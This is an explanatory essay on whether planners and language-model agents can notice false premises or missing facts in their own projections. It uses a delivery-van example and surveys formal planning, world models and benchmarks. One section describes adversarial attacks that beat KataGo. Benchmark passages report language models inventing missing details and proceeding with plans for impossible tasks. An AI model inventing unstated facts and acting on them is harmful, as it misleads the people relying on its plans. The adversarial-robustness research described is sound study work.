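# Whether model-based planning can detect invalid premises and missing information in its own projections

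## What a planner takes for granted when it looks ahead

A model-based planner chooses actions by simulating their consequences in a model of the world. For example, a route finder adds up travel times along roads the car has yet to drive, and a chess program plays out moves before making one. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau (2025) describes planning as prediction plus search, where a model predicts what each action would do and a search procedure looks through the predicted results for a course of action that reaches the goal.

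A planner bases its predictions on a description of the present and a set of rules about how it changes. Either can be false, incomplete or out of date, and the simulation will run just as smoothly. Whether the planner can notice the problem, from its own projections or in some other way, depends on how it represents the world and on what is wrong with that representation.

### States, actions and rollouts

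Suppose a van has to bring a parcel from a depot to a customer across a river. The trip takes 20 minutes by bridge or 35 by ring road. If the bridge is closed when the van arrives, the whole trip takes 80 minutes. Before the van leaves, the dispatcher can find out whether the bridge is open with a 2-minute call to the bridge office. The dispatcher's records list the bridge as open.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for example that the van is at the depot, the parcel is aboard and the bridge is open. An *action* is something the planner can choose, such as driving over the bridge. The *model* takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The planner also needs a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. This can be a *goal*, a condition that the final state must meet (the parcel is with the customer), or a *reward*, a number for each step whose total the planner tries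 to maximize (here, the negative of the minutes the step takes).

Write s₀ for the starting state and f for the model. A plan consisting of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ then produces

s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), …, sₙ = f(sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

and it solves the problem if sₙ meets the goal. Such a chain of simulated steps is a *rollout*, and the number of steps the planner looks ahead is its *horizon*. A planner that works with rewards compares rollouts by their return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on up to the horizon, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the model's predictions involve chance, the planner compares average returns.

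*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives pseudocode for the rollout procedure. Its inputs are a starting state, a rule for choosing actions, a number of steps and a model. Every state after the starting state is the model's output rather than an observation of the world, so small errors can grow from one step to the next.

For the van there are two short rollouts, one ending after 20 minutes and one after 35, and the planner picks the bridge.

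Most planners that act in the real world don't commit to a whole plan at once. In *receding-horizon control*, the planner looks ahead a fixed number of steps, takes only the first action, observes the result, and plans again from there. Updating the starting state after every real step gives considerable protection, but the observation can come too late. The van's first real step takes it to the bridge, and by the time anyone sees a barrier across the road, the 80-minute trip is under way. A new observation also doesn't correct a bad rule unless something in the system revises the rules.

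### Three ways to hold a model

A *symbolic planner* works from rules that people have usually written by hand. The standard language for these rules is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes as a pair of files. One defines the types of object, their possible relations and the available actions. The other lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Each action has effects and *preconditions*, which must hold before the action is possible. In an example from Nau, a robot can move between two loading docks only if it is at the first and the two are adjacent. Afterwards it is at the second, and everything not listed in the action's effects stays the same. This is a large premise, because it means that nothing moves unless the planner moves it. Classical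 planning assumes a static world with one actor, no chance events and full observability. Nau notes that most real environments break these assumptions, which may be fine if the resulting errors are rare and mild. Many symbolic planners also make the *closed-world assumption*, which *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) defines as complete domain knowledge: if a statement is true, the planner already has it. If a bridge is closed but nobody entered the closure in the file, the planner treats the bridge as open.

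A *learned world model* gets its rules from data. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. An encoder compresses the sensor readings into a *latent state*, typically a short list of numbers. In an influential system by Ha and Schmidhuber, it reduced a 64 by 64 pixel image to 32 numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward predictor scores the result. Such a model can leave out whatever doesn't help with prediction or control. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, reached superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without ever reconstructing the board or screen. A model like this may therefore have no entry for "bridge open" that anyone could look up and correct. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises compact latent models in robotics for the same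 reason. They make planning efficient but hide the physical structure that an inspector would want to see. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that inaccuracies in a learned model are especially harmful inside an optimisation process. An optimiser looks for the highest-scoring rollout, and a rollout can score highly because the model is wrong about it.

A language model can make predictions in text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that takes the interaction history and the agent's current action and produces the next observation, such as what a web page or command line would show. The system covers seven such domains. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), the predicted state and reward are sentences in ordinary language, and the agent compares its options by querying the model once for each candidate action. Those predictions depend on the agent's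 current understanding of the game's rules, which may be mistaken. Text is easier to inspect than a list of 32 numbers, but it also leaves things out. *From Word to World* (2025) points out that the true state of a text-based environment is richer than its description.

Language models can also write out a whole plan directly, and they have become good at it. Corrêa and colleagues gave 360 newly generated PDDL tasks to several models and to the best classical planners. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the strongest classical planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. Language models don't guarantee that their plans are valid or that they will find a plan where one exists, so the researchers ran each plan through a validation tool and discarded the failures. But the tool checks plans only against the two PDDL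 files, so if the task file lists a closed bridge as open, a plan that crosses it passes. The experiment measures skill at planning, and a planner can excel at that without any means of judging whether the description it was given is true.

### Chance and ignorance

A projection can be uncertain for two reasons. Zidan and colleagues separate *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment (the same action in the same state can turn out differently), from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the learner's incomplete knowledge and is worst where training data are thin. Whether the bridge is closed this morning is already settled when the van leaves, so that uncertainty is epistemic, and more evidence can reduce it. How long the van waits at traffic lights depends on chance, and more evidence only gives a better estimate of how much the wait varies.

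Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends partly on what the model includes. Zidan and colleagues list unobserved variables among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty, along with sensor noise and genuine randomness. A model might be trained on years of journey times, with the bridge closed on one day in twenty and no input that records the closures. It would treat the occasional 80-minute trip as noise and predict an average of 23 minutes for the bridge (19 days at 20 minutes and one at 80). That average is correct, but the model treats closures as chance when the dispatcher could find out about them by telephone, and a planner using the average has no indication that there is anything to check.

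### Four faults in a projection

Nau defines a classical planning problem as a model, a starting state and a set of goal states. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the planner's model from the true model, which may contain objects, properties or effects that the planner's model lacks. For example, a household robot asked for a heated chicken burger may not know where the burger is, whether it contains chicken, or how much heating time the microwave's "+" button adds. If the robot treats a guess as fact, the result can be what they call a silent failure, in which the plan runs although one of its premises is wrong.

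Comparing the planner's model with the true one reveals four faults. Any of them can occur in the van example, and in the first three the rollout still predicts a 20-minute trip over the bridge.

The starting state can be false. The records list the bridge as open, but the city closed it last night. The model can represent a closed bridge and its rules are correct, but this one entry is wrong. The van meets a barrier, and the trip takes 80 minutes. The phone call would have caught the error.

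The planner's model may contain a wrong rule. Suppose the bridge is open, as recorded, but the model lets vehicles of up to 7.5 tonnes cross when the actual limit is 3.5 tonnes. The loaded van weighs 5 tonnes, so it can't cross and loses the same hour as it would if the bridge were closed. The call may not help, because a dispatcher who asks whether the bridge is open will truthfully be told that it is. The wrong rule will also spoil tomorrow's plan and the plan for every other heavy van.

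A planner's model can omit a relevant fact. Suppose the bridge lifts for ships, and a ship is due just as the van will arrive, but the model doesn't include ships. The entry in the records is true when the van departs, and the rules are right on any day without a ship, yet the van finds the bridge closed. Someone at the bridge office might mention the ship unasked, but nothing in the model would lead the dispatcher to ask about it. This could also be called a wrong rule, since the rule for crossing lacks a precondition, and the line between the two is not sharp. A workable test is whether the correction can be stated in the model's existing terms. Changing 7.5 to 3.5 can be, but accounting for the ship requires a new term.

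A planner can judge whether a goal is reachable only as far as its model is right. If the customer wants the parcel within 15 minutes and no route is that fast, a planner that has tried every route can report that the goal is impossible. With a 30-minute deadline, the goal is reachable only if the bridge is open, because the ring road takes 35 minutes, so the answer depends on the same doubtful record as before. If the customer has moved to another city, the planner will still return a 20-minute plan to deliver the parcel to an empty building. A planner can also make the opposite mistake. Xiao and colleagues observe that a robot whose model lacks critical knowledge generally can't find any plan for its task, even when the task is feasible.

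### Why an absence is harder than a contradiction

A program needs two statements to compare before it can detect a contradiction. If the records list a bridge as open and this morning's traffic bulletin lists it as closed, the program can find the conflict without knowing which is right. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2026) gives an example from web browsing. A user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only a button to confirm the payment and another to cancel it, and the agent clicks a Submit button that isn't there. Liu and colleagues class this as a hallucination, a wrong belief about the environment, rather than a planning error, in which the beliefs are right but the action is wrong. The agent could have detected the false premise in the instruction by listing the buttons on the page.

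When information is missing, there is no second statement to compare with the first. The classic treatment is McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1996), the online edition of a 1980 paper. Its section *Missionaries and Cannibals* uses an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The preferred representation uses three numbers, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle runs from 331 to 000. Adding that there is a bridge upstream and that the boat leaks would not contradict the puzzle, but together these facts would make the three-number model useless, because it can't represent either.

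McCarthy proposes treating the completeness of the facts as a conjecture. A reasoner assumes that the facts it has are all the relevant ones, draws conclusions on that basis, and withdraws them if a new fact turns up. This assumption is safe in a river-crossing puzzle, where solvers accept it by convention, but at a real river it could be wrong. A program that has made a plan based on it can either carry out the plan at once or first look for facts that might change it.

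McCarthy argues that giving a leak a small probability does not solve this problem, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before leaks and bridges occur to them. These possibilities therefore never enter the list of cases that would receive probabilities. The three truth values that Liu and colleagues use (true, false and unknown) have the same limitation. If the bridge's status is blank in the records, its value is unknown, and a program can search for such blanks. But the model contains no claim about the ship, so there is nothing to mark as unknown.

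A well-developed theory covers how to plan for a possibility once someone has listed it. *Route Planning under Uncertainty* traces the *Canadian traveller problem* to work by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis in 1991. A driver knows how likely each road is to be snowed under, sees its condition only on reaching the intersection, and wants the policy with the lowest expected cost. In *Canadian Traveler Problem with Remote Sensing*, Bnaya, Felner and Shimony also let the driver check a distant road at some added cost, as the phone call does for the van. They show that finding the best policy is intractable in general, but the van's case, with two roads and one call, takes only simple arithmetic. That calculation needs a probability that the bridge is closed, and the dispatcher's records just list it as open. The planner therefore compares 20 minutes with 35, and the call can only add 2.

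## Which errors simulation alone can reveal

The dispatcher's planner estimates 20 minutes for the route over the bridge because the records list the bridge as open. Running more simulations can't reveal that the bridge is closed, because every rollout relies on those same records.

### A rollout brings no new evidence

A planner computes a rollout from its model, a starting state, the actions it is considering and, where chance is involved, a stream of random numbers. Zidan and colleagues write a learned world model as p_θ(s′, o′, r | s, a), the probability of the next latent state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the current state s and action a. Training has already fixed the model's parameters, θ, and the model infers the first s from past observations and actions. So even the observations in a rollout are outputs of the model.

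Information theory has a theorem for this situation, the *data-processing inequality*. Let W be the fact in question (whether the bridge is open), K everything the planner has before it simulates (records, rules, trained parameters), and R the rollouts. The planner computes R from K and from random numbers that have nothing to do with the bridge. Then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; K)

where I, the *mutual information*, measures in bits how much knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, processing data can preserve or lose information about the world but can't add any. The same assumptions give P(W | K, R) = P(W | K). Someone who has K, and has drawn all its consequences, should hold the same probability that the bridge is open after seeing the rollouts as before.

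Suppose the bridge is closed one day in twenty, but the records list it as open every day. The uncertainty about whether it is open today is about 0.29 bits. Even a million rollouts based on the records can't reduce that uncertainty, because the records list the bridge as open whether or not it is closed. Phoning the bridge office would remove the uncertainty completely.

Running a million rollouts gives a more precise estimate of the model's average trip time. If waits at traffic lights vary the simulated trip by a couple of minutes, a single rollout might take 22 minutes, while the average of a million will usually fall within a quarter of a second of the model's mean of 20 minutes. But the model has no variable for bridge closure, so the bridge is open in every rollout. If the bridge is actually closed, the average is an hour too short.

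### Conflicts, dead ends and disagreement

More simulation can still expose errors that make the planner's information contradict itself. Suppose one file gives the loaded van's weight as 5 tonnes, another gives the bridge's limit as 3.5 tonnes, and nobody has compared them. The first rollout that takes the van over the bridge stops at a failed precondition. A longer rollout can reveal a conflict that appears only late in the day, such as a sixth delivery that takes the driver past the legal limit on working hours.

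Simulation can also show that a goal is out of reach, but only with the actions on the planner's list. If a ferry would get the parcel across in 12 minutes but isn't on the list, even a flawless exhaustive search will report that a 15-minute delivery is impossible.

A planner with several separately trained models can compare their rollouts. If one predicts 20 minutes and another 80, at least one is wrong, and the planner has found a place where its knowledge is weak. Ensemble disagreement, the spread of the models' predictions for the same case, is useful for this reason, but it has a blind spot that a little algebra makes exact. Write the prediction of model i as

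truth + b + eᵢ

where b is an error common to all the models and eᵢ is that model's own error, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance σ². The average of N models then has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/N. Disagreement estimates σ². It contains no trace of b, because b cancels as soon as one prediction is subtracted from another.

Suppose three models predict 19, 20 and 21 minutes for a bridge that is closed. Their predictions span only 2 minutes, but their average is off by 60 minutes. Training a hundred more models on the same records would shrink σ²/N and leave b² at 3,600. Models in an ensemble often share training data, architecture and a list of variables, so close agreement is weak evidence against errors caused by any of these.

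### When every candidate model is wrong

A planner could instead keep a list of candidate models and shift its confidence among them as data arrive. Bayes' rule does this by setting

P(m | data) ∝ P(m) × P(data | m)

for each candidate m and then scaling the results so that they sum to 1. The scaling is where the trouble starts. All the confidence goes to models on the list, with no share held back for "none of these", and a model that was never on the list has probability zero and keeps it.

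Under standard conditions, as data accumulate, the planner's confidence in the candidate closest to the truth approaches 1, even if that candidate is a poor one. The closest candidate is the one with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ p(x) log [p(x) / qₘ(x)], where p is the true distribution of outcomes x and qₘ is the candidate's.

Suppose the city closes the bridge only for Sunday maintenance, on 35 percent of Sundays, which is again one day in twenty overall. The planner has three candidate models. In each, every day has the same chance of closure: 1, 5 or 20 percent. After 1,000 days with 50 closures, a planner that began with equal confidence in all three would favor the 5 percent model over the next most likely by more than 10¹⁷ to 1. It would calculate that it had almost no epistemic uncertainty left. It predicts an average of 23 minutes for the bridge and takes it every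 day. On Sundays the bridge actually averages 41 minutes, and the ring road would take 35. The other two models would also have led the planner to choose the bridge, so comparing all three would have given it no reason to doubt that choice.

### Options missing from the list

The ferry is a different kind of gap because the planner is missing an action. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, work out what a decision maker can do about such gaps. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. In their version, the decision maker initially knows only some of the states and actions. It also has a special action, *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action.

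The function D(j, t) gives the probability that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds when j actions remain hidden and all earlier attempts have failed. For someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, D rises with t because fewer places remain to try. It falls for a mathematician whose failed attempts suggest that no proof exists. It stays constant for random trials.

Everything turns on how fast D falls. With one hidden action, the chance that n attempts all fail is

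(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,n))

If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1), this product equals 1/(n+1), which shrinks to zero, so an agent that keeps exploring eventually finds the action. If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)², the product never drops below one half, and an agent that explores forever has an even chance of never finding the action. Halpern and colleagues prove that when discovery is too improbable, no algorithm can learn to act near-optimally, even if it is given the exact number of missing actions. When discovery is somewhat more likely, learning is possible but may take exponential time, and when it is likely enough, learning takes polynomial time. Their algorithm, URMAX, learns near-optimal behaviour whenever possible, without needing the number of missing actions.

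The theory depends on a decision maker that already suspects its list of actions is incomplete. If it has no such suspicion, Halpern and colleagues leave the hidden actions out, since they play no part in the decision. The theory also takes the probability of discovery, D, as an input, and it's hard to see where a delivery planner would get that probability for a ferry it has no concept of. The *explore* action also differs between settings. For a robot, it may mean trying out new movements. Halpern and colleagues say that in chess it means thinking, so computation alone could find the missing option there.

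### Computation, memory and stored data

The chess example points to a limit of the no-new-evidence argument. The data-processing inequality concerns the information K contains, and P(W | K, R) = P(W | K) describes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of K, which no real planner has done. The rules of chess determine whether a position is won, yet a program that searches the position can drastically and correctly change its estimate without any new outside information. So simulation can correct a mistake whenever the correction follows from information the planner already has. This was true of the two files on the van's weight and the bridge's limit, but not of the false entry in the records.

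Language models are a harder case because their K includes whatever their training text left in their parameters, which is usually far more than the problem statement. If asked to imagine that the parcel came late and list possible causes, a language model might well mention that some bridges lift for ships, even though the route planner has no term for ships. This is consistent with the inequality, since the fact was already in K and imagining the delay retrieved it. It also partly answers McCarthy's worry that a possibility nobody thinks of never gets a probability.

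The knowledge a model recalls this way is general and can be wrong. A model can recall that bridges lift, but not that the city closed this one last night. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a language model with no document to consult names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. They judge such claims against a *reference world*, a statement of what is true that stands outside the model. In this example the model has no access to the reference world, and asking it again only draws on the same memory. An imagined failure therefore gives the planner a reason to check something in the world, but doesn't replace the check.

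Stored data can reveal errors that simulation alone can't. The planner that takes the bridge every Sunday could sort its old journey times by weekday and compare them with its predictions. It would find that journeys took 41 minutes on Sundays and 20 on every other day, against a prediction of 23 for all of them. Comparing its three candidate models with one another could not have shown this, but the journey log can, because it records actual journey times. The check works only if a person or program sorts the data by weekday, and only for situations the log covers. The log can't expose a wrong weight limit if no heavy van has ever tried to cross the bridge, and it can't contain last night's closure.

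The check is much weaker when the planner generated the stored data itself, as the strongest Go programs did.

### Go programs that lost to a ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A Go program has the exact rules and the full board position, so the correct evaluation of every position follows from information it already has. Go is therefore one of the settings where enough simulation is most likely to reveal an error.

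Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to decide which continuations to examine. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict replies, and only the attacker's own moves were used as training data. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to later ones, and then increased KataGo's search.

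The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It rarely worked when KataGo used search, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely. The team then trained a new attacker against the patched program. This attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the attacker captures the ring by surrounding it. Training the new attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It plays at the level of a novice, and a beginner on the research team beat it.

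Against KataGo without search, the attacker won all 1,048 games. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games. The attacker won 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 at ten million, where one move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often fell sharply just one move before the capture. A safeguard triggered by low confidence would have reacted too late to save the game.

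To see which mistakes deeper search could correct, a Go expert on the team picked ten positions from lost games, each at the last moment when KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in each position with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight of the ten with 500,000. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion. The attacker had trained against deep search, and its traps took more moves to play out. Across 25 lost games at each search level, the decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture when KataGo searched deeply, compared with 6.4 when it searched less.

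This is partly because the same network that misjudges the ring also steers the search and scores the positions where it stops. Lines of play that the network rates as harmless get few visits. A complete search would find the error, but one is far from feasible for Go.

Other programs share the weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, programs that even top professionals almost never beat. The team's expert learned the method from the game records and used it by hand to beat Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits each. If these programs were combined in an ensemble, they might well all rate a doomed ring as safe.

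KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, traces the weakness to the training data. Rings are rare when the program plays itself, and what it learns about ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. The first remedy, begun in December 2022, was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions supplied from outside that already had a ring on the board. According to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, after two months the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many such positions and were still improving.

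The original attacker soon stopped winning, but retrained attackers still won games. After further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits against a version of KataGo from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked newer versions and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives results from their paper, except for the 27 percent figure, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, the project's own summary.

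| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
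| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won at most 4 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. Still, Tseng and colleagues found a winning attack against every system they tested, usually with a fraction of the compute used for the defence, and human players can learn to avoid these traps with little effort.

The "gift" attack resembles the bridge case. KataGo gives away two stones because it predicts that it can recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position (*superko*) forbids the recapture. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, yet its predictions did not change when KataGo's developer varied the rule in these positions. The rule almost never matters in ordinary play, so the network had apparently learned not to use that input. A model can therefore have a variable for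 the decisive fact without using it in its predictions. Search helps more here than with rings, because the mistake is only two or three moves deep.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Over 720 games that began with a ring on the board, the mixed network lost 23.9 percent to the original attacker, compared with 70.4 percent for a purely convolutional network. They didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attacker is easier to defend against than a new one. The purely convolutional network had learned from a million human games, with no self-play, and still lost most of its games. That counts against Tseng and colleagues' suggestion that self-play is the likely cause of the weakness, and fits the simpler explanation that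 rings are rare in any ordinary collection of games.

KataGo has been updated since the May 2024 version. In March 2026, its training site announced a strong new network, trained mostly on the project's public data with a new optimiser. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo's newer transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. Neither announcement includes a match between the new network and an attacker trained to beat it, which is the test every earlier defence failed.

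## Checking the goal and the stated premises before planning

Before a plan is used, a developer can check whether it satisfies the task description and whether the description allows any plan at all. Symbolic planning has exact definitions of both conditions and programs that check them. A language model given its task in prose has to do this checking as it reads, and models released up to early 2026 often did it badly.

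### How a validator works

*Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action a has preconditions PRE(a), adds the facts ADD(a) and deletes the facts DEL(a). It is applicable in s if PRE(a) ⊆ s, meaning that s contains every precondition, and it then leads to the state

(s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

A sequence of actions solves the task if each action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

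Here is a small model of the van's delivery, without the ring road. The van and the parcel start at the depot, the bridge is open, and the goal is "parcel at customer".

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | van at depot, parcel at depot | parcel in van | parcel at depot |
| Cross bridge | van at depot, bridge open | van at customer | van at depot |
| Unload | van at customer, parcel in van | parcel at customer | parcel in van |

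Suppose a planner proposes to cross the bridge and then unload. The van can cross because the starting state contains both "van at depot" and "bridge open". Crossing changes the state to {van at customer, parcel at depot, bridge open}. Unloading requires "parcel in van", which is not in this state, so the plan fails at its second step. The validator VAL reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions.

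*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan *executable* if each action can be applied when its turn comes, and *valid* if it also reaches the goal. A plan to load the parcel and cross the bridge is executable but not valid, because it leaves the parcel in the van. Adding the unloading step makes the plan valid.

A validator goes through the plan once, so the check takes little computation even for long plans, but it can't detect a false entry in the task file.

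### Proving that no plan exists

To show that a task is unsolvable, a planner has to rule out every sequence of actions. A task with n facts can have up to 2ⁿ states, which is about a million billion for 50 facts.

The van's task is small enough to work through by hand. Without "bridge open" in the starting state, loading is the only applicable action, and no action applies after it. The planner can reach only two states, and neither contains "parcel at customer", so no plan exists.

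In a larger task the planner can describe a set of states instead of listing its members. One such set contains every state in which the bridge isn't open and neither the van nor the parcel is at the customer. The starting state belongs to this set, no action leads out of it, and none of its members meets the goal. A separate program can check these facts without repeating the search, and a proof that can be checked in this way is called an *unsolvability certificate*. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) cites work on such certificates by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert from 2017 onwards, and calls the certificates unsatisfying as explanations. That seems right, because a dispatcher who learns that no action leads out of a set of states still doesn't know what to do about the parcel.

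The proof also depends on the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the file as false. If the file does not state that the bridge is open, vans cannot cross it, even if nobody recorded that it is closed. Another modeller might have used the fact "bridge closed" and let vans cross whenever that fact is absent. The same gap in the records would then have produced a plan that uses the bridge instead of a proof that delivery is impossible. An unrecorded fact can therefore lead to an unsafe plan or a false conclusion that no plan exists, depending on whether the modeller chose "open" or "closed", and either result will pass a check against the file.

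### From "impossible" to a fact worth checking

In 2010, Göbelbecker and colleagues proposed that a planner that can't find a plan should offer an *excuse*, a change to the task that would make it solvable. Some excuses change the starting state, and *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) places this work among methods that use such changes to explain why a task is unsolvable. For the van with no recorded bridge status, adding the fact "bridge open" makes the task solvable.

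Looking for the smallest change isn't enough. Adding "parcel at customer" to the starting state also changes only one fact, and it makes the goal true before the van has moved. A useful method has to restrict which facts it may change, for example to facts that no action in the model can bring about. In the van's model, that leaves only "bridge open" to add, which the dispatcher can check by telephone.

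An excuse identifies a hypothetical fact on which the answer depends, but it provides no evidence that the fact is true. It is also limited to the model's vocabulary, so it can't include anything the model has no term for, such as the ship.

Changing a task's actions or goals can also help show why it has no plan. *Task planning and explanation with virtual actions* (2022) adds invented actions to an unsolvable task. If the planner succeeds when given an invented action that opens a bridge, the model has no real action that does so. A related method in *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) simplifies the task until it has a solution, then looks for a necessary subgoal that the fuller version can't achieve. A user might ask, for example, why one taxi can't pick up all four passengers.

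The system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) answers the question "How can I make the task solvable?" with sets of goals to give up. For example, if a van has three deliveries due by noon and can make any two but not all three, giving up any one makes the task solvable. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so the list of answers can become very long.

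### Language models that get the task in prose

A language model has no list of preconditions to check unless someone supplies one. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derived 400 unsolvable cases from 100 planning tasks and recorded how often twelve models refused to plan. Some cases contain contradictory constraints, and others lack a piece of information, a necessary tool or an accessible image.

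GPT-5 refused 80 percent of the contradictory tasks but only 40 percent of those with missing information. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72 and 19 percent. All twelve models did worse on missing information, refusing an average of 33 percent of those tasks, compared with 72 percent of the contradictory ones. This is expected, since a model can't detect missing information by comparing two statements, as it can with a contradiction. Sun and colleagues observe that the models often made up the missing detail and carried on.

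Refusal rates for the other absences varied widely by model and by what was missing. When a necessary tool was missing, GPT-5 refused 75 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched GPT-5 on missing tools but refused 11 percent of the tasks with a missing image. Better planners did not always refuse more reliably. Gemini 3 Pro wrote correct complete plans for 71 percent of the solvable tasks and refused 43 percent of the cases with missing information. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct complete plans for 55 percent of the solvable tasks but refused 65 percent of the cases with missing information.

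Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in five domains, ten of them unsolvable. In one of the unsolvable tasks, they removed the only truck in the destination city. Each task had a hidden PDDL model behind its prose description, so they could be certain which ones were unsolvable. They tested two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. These are non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, which don't work through a problem at length before answering, so the results describe an older generation of models.

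Models recognised the problem in only 32 of the 360 episodes on unsolvable tasks. When they had to write a complete plan in advance, they recognised it 22 times, and 13 of those came from a single task in which a robot's grippers can never pick anything up. On solvable tasks, a model wrongly declared that no plan existed in 1 of 1,440 episodes. This low error rate is weak evidence of precision, because the models rarely answered "unsolvable" at all.

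In a third of the episodes, the model acted step by step through a set of tools, and a single inapplicable action ended the attempt. One tool was a harmless query that returned the current state, which the model was advised in its instructions to use when unsure. Only 7.3 percent of actions followed such a query, and agents never used it in 58 percent of the episodes in which they acted.

The best success rate on solvable tasks fell from 78 percent for written plans to 40 percent for step-by-step action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this drop wasn't forced on the agents, since an agent could have gathered the full description first, written the whole plan and then carried it out. Adding a second call to the same model as a critic didn't help. The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state, so it had no new evidence to offer. They recommend that a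 validator intercept inapplicable actions before they take effect. (Watching for surprises after the start is a separate matter, which comes later.)

### What reasoning changes

Recognising that a task is impossible can take much more work than guessing at a plan. To show that a maze has no route, for example, a solver must follow every branch to its end. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and asked them to find the shortest path or state that none existed. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 claimed a path in 25 of 28 unreachable mazes. With a medium reasoning budget, it did so in 6.

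*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) makes a similar comparison on everyday planning problems in Bangla, such as appointments, ferry journeys and relief supplies. Of its 1,000 problems, 256 are impossible, often by a narrow margin. In one, a student needs 10 minutes at a print shop that opens at 8:00 and then 25 minutes to reach an exam hall. She can make it if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30. Without reasoning, the open model Qwen3.5-27B flagged 64 percent of the impossible problems but also rejected 41 percent of the solvable ones. With reasoning, it flagged 90 percent and wrongly rejected 2 percent, so it was better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to reject problems.

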